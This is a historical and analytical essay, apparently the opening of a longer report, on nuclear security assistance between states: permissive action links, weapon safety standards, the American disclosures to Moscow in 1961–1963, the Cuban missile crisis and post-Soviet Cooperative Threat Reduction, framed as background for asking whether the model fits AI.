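# How states help one another secure nuclear weapons, and whether the model fits AI

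## What nuclear security help is and what it protects

Between 1961 and 1963 American officials told the Soviet Union about a new lock for nuclear weapons, called a permissive action link (PAL). It keeps a weapon unarmed until somebody enters the right code. The United States was preparing to fit the lock to its weapons in Western Europe, which were meant for use against Soviet forces, and the officials hoped that Soviet commanders would fit something similar to their own. Such a lock would make it much harder for a rogue Soviet officer to fire a missile without orders, but it would not reduce Moscow's ability to order a launch against American cities.

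Nuclear security help is assistance that one state (the helper) gives another (the recipient) so that the recipient can better protect its nuclear weapons, or the material for making them, against accident, theft and misuse. The helper can provide ideas, equipment, training or money, but does not take control of the weapons. In the main publicly known cases, the United States was the helper, and the recipients ranged from France, an ally, to the Soviet Union and China. Whether rival developers of advanced AI could help one another in a similar way depends on the details of these cases, starting with what the states were trying to protect and how.

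### Four dangers and the measures against them

A nuclear weapon can do harm against its owner's wishes in ways that have little in common. It can go off in an accident, the troops who look after it can fire it without orders, or thieves can steal it. Small amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the metals that make a nuclear explosion possible, can also leave a factory. A measure against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. For example, making a warhead fireproof does not make it harder to steal.

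Weapon safety covers measures to prevent accidental detonation, while weapon security covers measures to prevent theft, seizure and unauthorized use. American engineers treat the prevention of unauthorized use as a separate field called use control. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history of the American laboratory by someone who worked on weapon safety there, defines use control by the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear explosion after physical security had failed. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual for the armed forces, defines it more widely, as all the measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. The wider definition is more useful here because a weapon's lawful custodians are usually the people best placed to fire it without orders.

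Accidental detonation was a limited worry at first. Crews of the earliest American bombers kept a bomb's nuclear core in a separate capsule and inserted it only when preparing for a strike. As Stevens explains, this separation gave absolute protection against everything except deliberate human action. In the mid-1950s designers began to seal the core inside its shell of high explosive at the factory, mainly because this used scarce material more efficiently. After that, a plane crash or a fire could in principle cause a nuclear explosion, and designers could only make one unlikely.

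One answer was the environmental sensing device (ESD), which blocks arming unless it senses the conditions of a real launch or drop. A missile warhead goes through hard acceleration, then free fall, then sharp braking as it re-enters the atmosphere. The ESD allows arming only if it registers these conditions in the right order, which does not happen when a warhead falls off a lorry or burns in a hangar. Stevens dates the first ESDs in American warheads to 1958, and engineers added them to older weapons between 1959 and 1961. An ESD also makes a stolen missile warhead harder to set off on the ground, so a safety device can also serve as use control. The Department of Defense called safety and use control inseparable in its 1996 manual.

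Insensitive high explosive makes a weapon less likely to detonate in an accident or attack. The ordinary high explosive around a nuclear core can detonate if a bullet or burning fuel reaches it, but the insensitive kind is so hard to set off by shock or heat that designers treat the chance as negligible. Some American weapons don't use it because it is heavier and bulkier, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. With or without it, every American weapon must be designed so that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million.

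The two-person rule is the oldest and cheapest protection against unauthorized use. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and the people present must be screened for reliability and know the task well enough to recognize a wrong act by one another. The rule needs no technology, and a state can adopt it from a description alone. It can fail if two people conspire or a whole unit mutinies. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon, protects against this because the unit can hold the weapon and still lack the code. The U.S. Air Force's *Surety*, a doctrine text for commanders, lists coded locks, personnel monitoring and the two-person rule as examples of measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use.

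Guarded storage and guarded transport protect a weapon from theft. Walls, fences and heavy doors cannot keep out a well-equipped attacker indefinitely, but they slow him down, and sensors placed far from the weapon detect him early. The guards can stop him if the barriers delay him after detection for longer than the guards need to arrive in strength. The Department of Defense also plans for the guards failing. Its standard calls for any action necessary to regain control of a weapon immediately, and the department tests its sites with mock attacks. A weapon on a road or railway has fewer barriers around it than one in a bunker, so its protection depends more on escorts and hardened vehicles.

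Theft of material calls for a less dramatic discipline, material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). Protection means guards, fences and detectors at the gates. Control means rules about who may enter a vault, with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Accounting is bookkeeping with a set of scales. For any period, the staff of a plant calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

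Measurement errors can keep a plant's books from balancing even when nothing has been stolen. A plant that handles a tonne of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent could be off by ten kilograms, more than a bomb needs. If an employee took a few grams at a time, the loss might never show up in the totals. Accounting therefore cannot replace the detectors at the gate or the rules for the vault. A state that kept poor records for decades may not know how much material it should have.

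### Always and never

The Department of Defense says a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Deterrence depends on "always", because an enemy would have less to fear if it thought that the weapons might fail or that a surprise attack could keep the order from reaching them. The weapons must "never" detonate otherwise because even one mistake could do enormous damage.

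The two demands call for opposite designs. To make a device reliable, an engineer adds parallel paths, so that if one component fails, another does its work. Early American designers gave each detonator two wires for this reason. To make a device safe, the engineer puts barriers in series, so that all of them must open before the device can detonate. Suppose that a barrier fails in one accident out of a thousand. Two such barriers, if their failures are independent, both fail in one accident out of a million. But if each barrier also fails to open for one lawful order in a thousand, the pair will block about two lawful orders in a thousand.

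American planners have been much stricter about preventing unwanted detonations than about preventing duds. In the 1940s, when there was material for only a few bombs, the goal was no more than one dud in fifty thousand uses. Stevens describes a committee that relaxed this to one in a hundred by the early 1950s, as the stockpile grew. The current standard for unwanted nuclear detonations is one in a million accidents and, in ordinary handling, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. The difference makes sense because a second weapon can hit a target that a dud missed, but nothing can make up for an accidental explosion in a city.

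A coded lock supports "never" but makes "always" somewhat harder to guarantee. American officers resisted PALs for years because they feared that a malfunction, or a code that did not arrive, would leave them with unusable weapons in a crisis. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, answered the objection in a memorandum attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order that put PALs on American weapons in Europe. He wrote that the lock was simple enough not to make the weapon itself less reliable, but that somebody had to get the code to the weapon in time. He thought this was manageable wherever commanders could already transmit an order to fire. If necessary, they could also release the code to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready as one without a lock.

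Wiesner's reassurance implies that a lock protects a weapon only as well as the owner handles its code, so the owner can undo that protection without touching the hardware. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, claimed that the Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that crews used checklists confirming this until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which is not quite a denial that the dials were set to zero. Whoever is right, a helper can explain how a lock works and still have no say over who keeps the code.

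### From a coded switch to a lock inside the warhead

The PALs of 1962 were modest devices. Kennedy's order covered all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, the Western alliance, whether American or allied troops would fire them. This was the broadest of his five options. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and to be complete by August 1964. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that opened on a preset number. Some bombs and the short-range weapons would get mechanical combination locks for the time being. The plan included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that there was hardly room for one.

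Wiesner set out four aims that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He judged that the available hardware would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. It could not fully achieve the last aim, so he wanted research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. He also asked for an electronic lock that designers would build into every future weapon.

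Later PALs sit deep inside the weapon and take codes of up to twelve digits, where the earliest took three or four. After a limited number of wrong entries, the weapon locks up or disables itself. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual lists two other safeguards used alongside PALs. Command disablement lets custodians disable critical parts of a warhead, and active protection systems may detect tampering and respond in the same way. According to the manual, though, PALs only delay unauthorized use. The delay gives loyal troops time to recover the weapon, so even weapons with the most elaborate locks still need guards.

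Even the United States, which invented PALs, was slow to install them. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that various short-range weapons still had none.

The two generations differ in how easily states can share them. An official can convey the idea of a coded switch in a few sentences, and a competent weapons laboratory can then build its own. A lock inside the warhead is harder to share. Explaining one in detail reveals something about how the helper's own warheads work, and fitting one to a foreign weapon would require learning how that weapon works, which its owner has every reason to hide. Insensitive explosive raises the same difficulty because it changes the design of the warhead itself, while fences, radiation detectors and accounting software barely raise it. Measures are therefore harder to share the closer they are to the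 nuclear core, though the easy ones can matter just as much to a state whose main danger is theft.

### What falls outside the subject

Nuclear security help is meant to change who can set off a state's weapons and under what conditions, without changing the number or power of those weapons. It differs from help with building weapons, such as the nuclear weapons technology the Soviet Union gave China in the 1950s. The two kinds of help sometimes overlap, because some knowledge about how to keep a warhead from exploding is also knowledge about how it explodes. This is one reason treaties and national laws restrict what a helper may pass on.

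Stationing one's own weapons with allies also differs from helping another state secure its weapons. Under the NATO arrangements described in the 1996 manual, American units keep custody of the weapons intended for allied forces until a valid order releases them. Kennedy's 1962 order therefore had the United States lock its own weapons, partly to guard against its allies. Telling Moscow about the locks, by contrast, counts as help to another state.

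The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-armed states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognize them as nuclear-armed states.

### The main cases

Help has taken several forms. In negative guidance, which American scientists used with France, the helper tells the recipient whether its own idea is on the right track but supplies no design. Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), an American programme begun by the Nunn-Lugar law of 1991, paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), an agreement signed in December 1994, let American and Russian weapons laboratories work together on protecting warheads.

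China is the hardest case to classify. It asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material went further, and in 2016 China and the United States opened a joint Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI, 2026). Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the center in July 2026.

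| Years | Helper | Recipient | What the helper shared | What the helper withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | United States | Soviet Union | The idea and purpose of PALs | Detailed designs |
| From the early 1970s | United States | France | Negative guidance on French work on PALs | American designs |
| From 1991 | United States | Russia and other Soviet successor states | Money, equipment and training for guarding, moving and dismantling weapons (CTR), and for MPC&A | Warhead designs |
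| From 1994 | United States and Russia | Each other | Joint laboratory work on warhead safety and security (WSSX) | Classified design information |
| 1990s and 2010s | United States | China | Laboratory exchanges; a joint training center, opened in 2016 | PAL technology |
| From 2001 | United States | Pakistan | Helicopters, night-vision and nuclear detection equipment, training | PAL technology |

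## The shared-danger argument and the American disclosures to Moscow, 1961–1963

The usual case for helping a rival protect its nuclear weapons starts from a danger that both sides share. Written out, it has four premises:

1. An accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation anywhere endangers the helper.
2. The helper knows how to make such a detonation less likely.
3. Sharing that knowledge costs the helper less than the danger it removes.
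4. The recipient will accept the help and use it.

If all four are true, a state should share what it knows, even with an enemy. But any one of them can be false while the others are true. A rival's badly guarded weapons may endanger a state that has no remedy to offer, or only one that would also help the rival build better warheads. A recipient may also reject a good lock because it does not trust the lock's makers.

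The American disclosures to the Soviet Union are a good test of the first premise because the two states were enemies, so goodwill cannot explain them. Soviet commanders kept their weapons mainly for use against the United States and its allies. American officials had little to gain from better Soviet locks unless a mishap with Soviet weapons could hurt Americans.

### How a Soviet mishap could reach Americans

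Weak Soviet controls could endanger Americans directly through an unauthorized launch. A Soviet officer with a working missile, a willing crew and no lock to stop him could destroy an American base or city while his government was still trying to find out what he was doing.

The danger can also be indirect. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of why states share or withhold nuclear protection, points out that a government in a crisis may mistake a nuclear accident for an attack and retaliate against a state that had attacked nobody. The economist Thomas Schelling had written in 1960, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, about how accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief could start a war, so the idea was familiar to people who worked on arms control before the first disclosure to Moscow.

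Ding's claim that such an explosion anywhere threatens peace everywhere is probably too strong. If a warhead had caught fire and exploded at a depot in Siberia during a quiet month, it would have been a disaster for the people nearby, but American leaders would have had time to learn what had happened and no particular reason to expect an attack. The same explosion in East Germany during a confrontation over Berlin could have started a war within the hour. The strength of the first premise therefore depends on where the weapon is and how frightened the two governments already are.

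American officials also saw the danger in their own arsenal. In late 1960 a congressional subcommittee inspected NATO's nuclear sites and recommended electronic devices to tighten American custody of the weapons. In a talk on the history of PALs, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) quoted an American who used to worry that General Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, "was not stable" and could under certain conditions launch the force himself. Officials who had found such gaps in their own arrangements could hardly assume that the Soviet ones, which they knew much less about, were better.

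### The disclosures, with a crisis in the middle

The first disclosure came in 1961, in a magazine article that the Pentagon helped to prepare. Kennedy had not yet ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe, so the United States was disclosing the idea of better control before using it widely itself.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then made the control of Soviet weapons urgent. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, ninety miles from Florida. Americans had to wonder whether the officers there would wait for orders from Moscow, and whether the Cuban leader Fidel Castro had any say over the missiles.

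Historians learned most of this only after the Cold War. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer 1995) reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first seriously considered giving Castro command over Soviet forces in Cuba, including short-range rockets and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Only the medium-range missiles would have stayed under Moscow's command. Khrushchev decided against it. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, Castro cabled him to urge a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba, which suggests how he might have used nuclear weapons under his command.

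The Soviet commander in Cuba, Issa Pliev, was a trusted friend of both Khrushchev and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky. In September Malinovsky's staff drafted an order that would have let Pliev fire tactical nuclear missiles at an invading force if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other means of defence, but Malinovsky did not sign it. On 22 and 25 October he sent Pliev cables forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without explicit permission. Pliev nevertheless reported on 26 October that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and he asked for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if an invasion looked imminent. Moscow immediately rejected both.

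The weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards, so no lock would have stopped Pliev from getting round his orders if he had secured the cooperation he needed from troops all along the chain of command.

On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. Moscow was unsure what had happened, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that Castro had ordered Soviet troops to fire.

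This evidence supports the first premise, with a qualification. Kramer judges that the procedural safeguards held up well, and Pliev did ask permission before acting. But the shooting down of the U-2 shows that Soviet officers under threat could break a rule about the use of force while their government was trying to avoid a war, and the men who guarded the nuclear warheads were under the same threat. Glaeser (2025) looks to the crisis for lessons about present-day conflicts, and one of its two subjects is the loss of political control over forces in the field.

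American officials did not know about Pliev's requests or Malinovsky's unsigned order, so neither can explain why they spoke to Moscow about locks. They acted on a general suspicion, which turned out to be reasonable.

The most prominent disclosure came in December 1962, less than two months after the crisis. At an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Department of Defense, described American measures against accidental and unauthorized use, including the new locks. He hoped the Soviet Union would take similar measures. His speech was harder for Moscow to dismiss than the magazine article because he was a senior official, and it showed Soviet readers that the American government wanted them to have the information.

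Conversations followed in 1963. Scientists from both blocs attended the Pugwash conferences as individuals and could discuss what diplomats could not. Pugwash (1963) records that the eleventh conference met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, from 20 to 25 September, and that three Soviet members sat on the continuing committee. Scientists like these could ask how a lock worked and report the answer to officials who would never have asked an American themselves. A meeting in Chicago the same year was another chance to pass on the idea.

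None of these channels required the Soviet government to ask for help or admit a weakness. It did not even have to reply.

### Why describing the lock was enough

Schelling, an arms control adviser to the American government and a friend of McNaughton's, later remarked on how simple the early lock was. The US Department of State's *NSA categories of DOE designed PAL systems* (1975) supports his remark by describing PALs as "coded switches".

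A weapons engineer who heard about the idea of a coded switch could work out most of the rest, including where in the arming circuit to put it and why someone other than the crew should keep the code. Fitting the switch into a particular Soviet warhead was harder, but Soviet engineers could do that without American help.

The disclosure also revealed little about how to defeat the American version. A coded lock protects a weapon mainly through its code, and an enemy who knows that the lock exists still has to find the right number. But an exact wiring diagram might show a thief where to bypass the switch. This is a good reason to publish the concept and keep the design secret, as American officials did.

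The second and third premises were therefore easy to satisfy in 1961–1963. The United States could explain its remedy in a speech, and a Soviet reader could not use it to build a more powerful bomb. Ding argues that this simplicity made the transfer possible. More complex devices require scientists to work together long enough to pass on know-how without giving away secrets, which takes trust that Washington and Moscow did not have in 1962.

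### The full-alert objection

Some American officials objected that the help might leave the United States facing a Soviet force that was under better control but also closer to launch. If Soviet leaders worried about losing control of their weapons, they had a reason to store warheads away from the missiles and the crews. With locks they could worry less, and they might more readily put the whole force on full alert in a crisis. This is an early example of readiness risk, the risk that a state with safer weapons keeps them assembled or on alert more often.

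The objection was plausible, because locks made American commanders more willing to place their own weapons in exposed positions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had at first argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. According to Bellovin, the generals accepted PALs once they saw that they could deploy locked weapons near the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

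Soviet behaviour during the Cuban missile crisis also gives the objection some support. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, a survey of Cold War crises, notes that the Soviet Union raised its nuclear alert less than the United States did in October 1962. If fear of losing control was part of the reason, a lock would have removed a useful restraint. But Khrushchev had other reasons for caution. His long-range force was much smaller than the American one, and a full alert might have provoked the attack he was trying to avoid.

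Officials still judged that disclosure was in the American interest. The best argument for this is that Moscow would go to full alert in a grave enough crisis whether or not its weapons had locks, and it would then be much better for everyone if they did. Suppose that a lock makes an unauthorized launch ten times less likely on any given day of alert. The Soviet force would have to spend more than ten times as many days on alert before the total risk of such a launch went up. Locks do not reduce the other dangers of an alert, such as a hasty decision by leaders who hold the codes and believe that an attack is coming. The judgement was sound if unauthorized use was the larger danger, but nobody in 1962 had the numbers to prove it.

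### Whether Moscow took the advice

Moscow eventually put coded locks on much of its nuclear force. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, described Soviet missile crews of the later Cold War who could not launch without codes from the General Staff. The locks came after the American disclosures, so the disclosures may have persuaded Moscow to adopt them, but the Cuban crisis alone could also have done so.

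Kramer's account favours the crisis as the explanation for Soviet technical controls. Soviet leaders had worried about unauthorized use well before October 1962, and he finds that the crisis led them to add elaborate technical devices to their strict procedures. This applied above all to weapons abroad, where an enemy could cut communications. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in October 1964, changed many of his military policies but was just as determined to keep nuclear forces under political control.

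Moscow's treatment of its allies also suggests that it was anxious enough about who could touch its warheads that it would probably have thought of a lock on its own. Soviet forces supplied Eastern European armies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but kept all the warheads themselves. In East Germany, special Soviet troops controlled about sixteen storage sites, and the East German government had no say in where the sites were or how the troops ran them. Similar agreements with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland followed between 1965 and 1967. A senior Eastern European officer later said that even Soviet officials could not enter the bunkers unless they were directly responsible for them. The earliest storage agreements predate the Cuban crisis, and none of these controls depended on an American idea.

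However, a lock can guard against unauthorized use by the custodians themselves, which custody cannot. The special troops at an East German bunker could keep out the East Germans and still, in principle, use the weapons. Through their disclosures, the Americans offered Moscow an answer to that problem, the coded switch, and let it know that they thought such a switch compatible with fighting a war. This might have reassured Soviet generals who feared, as American generals had, that a lock would leave them with useless weapons.

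No available evidence shows that the American disclosures led the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons. Kramer calls his own conclusions tentative, since he worked from Eastern European archives and the most important documents are in Moscow. He also cautions that the lessons of Cuba may not have been the most important influence on Soviet nuclear command in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union would most likely have built its locks anyway, perhaps somewhat later. That would make the disclosures a modest success at best, but a magazine article, a speech and a few conversations took almost no effort, and even a small chance of getting locks onto Soviet missiles a year earlier would have justified them.

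### Why a state might offer help

The shared-danger argument speaks of accidental and unauthorized detonations together, but the fears behind it are different and call for different kinds of help. A state may also have reasons for helping that have little to do with fear:

- **Accidental war.** The helper fears that an accident or a false alarm will start a war that neither government wants. It will want the recipient to have weapons that survive fires and crashes, and reliable ways of explaining what has happened.
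- **Rogue officers.** The helper fears that the recipient's own troops will use a weapon without orders. Coded locks and the two-person rule address this most directly.
- **Theft by third parties.** The helper fears that terrorists, or another government, will take a weapon or the material for one. Guards, fences and good accounts matter more here than anything inside the warhead.
- **Influence and intelligence.** The helper wants some say over the recipient's arsenal, or a closer look at it. For this it needs contact, such as visits, joint projects or equipment that its own engineers must maintain.

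Fear of rogue officers explains what the United States chose to share in 1961–1963, since a permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch, guards against misuse by people who already hold the weapon. The wider purpose was to avoid an accidental war, but a PAL would have done little to stop a false alarm on Soviet radar from starting one. Theft was a minor concern. The closest the Soviets came to that problem was with Castro, an ally who wanted a say in the use of weapons on his own soil.

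The desire for influence or intelligence can have played only a small part in the American disclosures. A published speech gives the speaker no access to anybody's weapons. American scientists at Pugwash may have learned something about Soviet thinking from the questions they heard, but the Pentagon did not need to disclose a lock for them to learn it. The help was probably easier to accept because these motives mattered little. Soviet engineers could build a lock from their own parts, with codes that only their own government knew, so they did not have to worry that an American had hidden something inside it.

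The physicist Harold Agnew thought every nuclear state should get the same help. He had studied coded locks for Congress in 1960 and later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of PALs, in a newspaper interview that Ding quotes. He named India, Pakistan, China and Iran, and said that preventing unauthorized use mattered most.

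The Soviet case supports Agnew in showing that hostility need not rule out help. It is weaker support for the rest of his list. A Soviet missile fired without orders could have hit an American city, while an Indian or Pakistani one would most likely hit the other country. The United States would have strong reasons to prevent that too, but the danger to Americans would be less direct, and officials might give up less to reduce it. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a promise to help it as soon as it "joins the club" could have looked like an invitation. In any case, American governments did not follow Agnew's rule, since they refused PAL technology to both China and Pakistan.

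## Guarding, moving and counting: help after the Soviet collapse

In 1962 American officials worried that a Soviet officer might fire a missile without orders, but by 1992 they worried more that somebody might sell a warhead or the metal inside it. The Soviet Union had broken up in December 1991, leaving its nuclear weapons in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the official history of the American aid programme that followed, puts the arsenal at about 27,000 weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that ran the programme, puts it at 30,000. The gap gives some idea of how little anyone outside Moscow knew about the arsenal.

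### A rival too weak to guard its weapons

On paper, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had become the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers. Ukraine had almost 2,000 long-range warheads and Kazakhstan about 1,400, but the three countries could not simply use the weapons they held. In February 1992 the American ambassador in Kazakhstan reported that the country did not control the weapons on its soil, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that collects declassified documents. The weapons still needed guards, and someone had to pay those guards.

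In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that workers at Russia's two weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had not been paid for three months. The embassy said this made thefts more likely, though not certain. The few Russian soldiers still at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, had no ammunition, fuel or suitable clothing, according to *Plutonium Mountain*, Harrell and Hoffman's (2013) history of the site.

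The records were no better. In the summer of 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, disclosed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much more than American analysts had thought. Even one ten-thousandth of that, 120 kilograms, would be enough for several bombs.

A mishap with another state's weapons therefore still endangered the helper, as the first premise of the shared-danger argument holds, but the danger now came from a state too poor to look after what it owned, and from possible buyers. American officials believed that Iran and Iraq were searching the region for bomb material. A PAL was little help against this kind of theft, because a thief who only wants the plutonium does not need the code.

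The second premise, that the helper knows how to reduce the danger, also needs rewording for this period. Russian officers knew how to guard a warhead but lacked money for equipment, fuel and wages, so the United States could help a great deal without teaching them anything new. American expertise mattered more in accounting, because the Soviet system had relied on closed cities and loyal staff more than on exact measurement.

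### The Nunn-Lugar law and the Russian reply

Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law, the basis of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), in late 1991. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, sponsored it. Congress initially authorized $400 million to help the new states gather their weapons in fewer and safer places, keep count of them, dispose of those that arms treaties required them to give up, and find civilian work for weapons scientists.

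In June 1992 Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the agreement that gave the programme its legal basis in Russia. The Russian parliament had played no part in the negotiations, and its members were suspicious. One committee chairman asked Mikhailov, who had led the Russian side, whether the offer was pure altruism. Mikhailov replied that senior Russian officials feared an accident in moving, dismantling or storing weapons. He added that Russia would have to stop dismantling weapons if it could not transport and store the material safely, which would undermine arms cuts both presidents wanted.

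Mikhailov said he had turned down American requests to monitor Russian military research, inspect new weapons or watch any stage of dismantlement, and that his ministry's technicians would inspect all equipment entering or leaving the country. Some members still thought the help was a trap, and one remarked that the "only place to find free cheese is a mouse trap."

Parliament recommended accepting the help anyway. Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of its defence committee, told Harahan that two considerations had been persuasive. Russia needed to protect the warheads that crossed its territory every year. It also wanted back all the warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and the senators had promised those states money for dismantlement if they ratified the arms treaties. The second consideration had little to do with theft, so the fourth premise, that a recipient will accept and use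 the help, does not require the recipient to share the helper's fears.

### Blankets, containers and railcars

Russia had to move thousands of warheads by rail and road. The 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian General Staff that looks after warheads, was already replacing 1,600 to 1,700 ageing missile warheads a year. It also had to bring weapons home from Central Europe and the other former Soviet republics. The Soviet Union had used more than 500 storage sites for warheads and nuclear material, and Russia later planned to keep only about 100, which meant more shipments by train. The directorate's commander, General Yevgeny Maslin, and his colleagues concluded that transport was one of the weakest points in the system.

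The first American purchase was armoured blankets. An agreement of June 1992 set aside up to $5 million for 500 sets. The Pentagon took the first 200, made of nylon, from army stocks in Europe and delivered them in July. It then bought 250 sets made of Kevlar, which reached Moscow by June 1993. Russian troops used the blankets to protect warheads in transit from fire and bullets, though blankets could not stop a gang from hijacking the whole train. The troops could use them without opening a container or telling an American what was in it.

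Other agreements in 1992 covered containers for plutonium and enriched uranium, kits to convert the railcars that carried weapons, and the design of a large storage facility. The Pentagon also estimated that it would need $10 million to supply Russian emergency teams with more than 1,000 items, including protective suits, radiation detectors and tools to cut open a wrecked vehicle.

Russia began the withdrawal without American equipment. Its troops had brought the last tactical, or short-range, warheads out of Ukraine by May 1992, two months before the first blankets arrived. The equipment could help more with the long-range warheads, which moved later. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Russian generals asked for help moving hundreds of warheads by rail from missile bases and naval ports to central storage. They also asked for better equipment at the storage sites, although Russian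 leaders had insisted in 1992 that these sites were secure.

### What three states received for giving up their weapons

In a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Sending the warheads to Russia would make one government responsible for the whole arsenal and reduce by three the number of countries where a warhead could be stolen.

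**Kazakhstan** promised to eliminate the nuclear weapons on its territory within seven years. When Nunn and Lugar visited in November 1992, President Nursultan Nazarbayev asked how much of the money his country could expect. Lugar said $100–200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles, and possibly more for removing warheads. Nazarbayev also asked that Kazakh experts, not only Russians, train in the United States. The last weapons left the country in 1995.

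**Belarus** had the fewest weapons and the least to bargain with. It too received American money for securing and dismantling weapons, and the last missiles left in 1996.

**Ukraine** bargained hardest. By late 1992 its government was publicly claiming ownership of the warheads. In January 1994 it agreed with the United States and Russia to send them to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American help with dismantlement, and security assurances. In December 1994, in Budapest, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and made similar promises to Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

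American aid was thus only part of what Ukraine received for giving up its weapons, and perhaps not the most important part. Ukraine could use the fuel and the dismantling equipment whatever Russia did next, but the security assurances depended on Russia's willingness to keep them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### How to protect a storeroom of uranium

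Nuclear material needed a different kind of help than warheads did, because it was kept in laboratories and factories where people worked with it every day. Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and others began working with Russian laboratories to secure and account for the material. They eventually persuaded the American energy department and the Russian atomic ministry to launch a broad programme of material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A).

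An imaginary Russian research institute keeps 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a ground-floor storeroom. The storeroom has a wooden door, a wax seal and a paper ledger, and the nearest armed guards need fifteen minutes to reach it. Securing the uranium starts with a survey, in which Russian and American specialists establish where the uranium is, who has keys, which doors people actually use and how long a thief would need.

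Suppose they find that a burglar could get in and out in eight minutes, while the guards take fifteen to arrive. The institute installs a steel vault, which raises the burglar's time to twenty-four minutes: one to get over the fence, one to cross the yard, three to get through the outer door, fifteen to open the vault and four to get away. If the only alarm goes off when the vault opens, he still escapes, because he needs only four more minutes. With an alarm on the fence, the guards arrive about ten minutes before he can leave. The institute needs the vault as well as the fence alarm, because with the old door he would be gone before the guards arrived, even if the alarm went off at the fence.

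None of this stops an employee with a pass and a key, who is the more likely thief in an institute that cannot pay its staff. The institute adds a second lock, so nobody can enter the vault alone, and puts radiation detectors at the exits. Enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, and a thief can hide it in lead, so a metal detector stands beside each radiation detector to detect the lead.

Counting comes last. The staff weigh and measure everything, put tamper-proof seals on the containers and enter the results in a computer. They can later check a sealed container by its number and seal, without measuring the contents again.

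| Layer | Thief it stops | Thief who may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the fence, with guards nearby | An outsider breaking in | An employee with a pass |
| Steel doors and vault | An outsider, for long enough to let the guards arrive | An employee with a key |
| Two locks with separate key-holders | An employee acting alone | Two employees acting together |
| Radiation and metal detectors at exits | An employee carrying material out | One who has bribed the gate guard |
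| Measured inventory and seals | An employee who takes a little at a time and alters the ledger | Anyone who stole before the first count |

The first count matters most in a country with poor records. If somebody took five kilograms of nuclear material in 1992 and the institute first measured its stock in 1996, the new records would balance and the theft would not show up in them.

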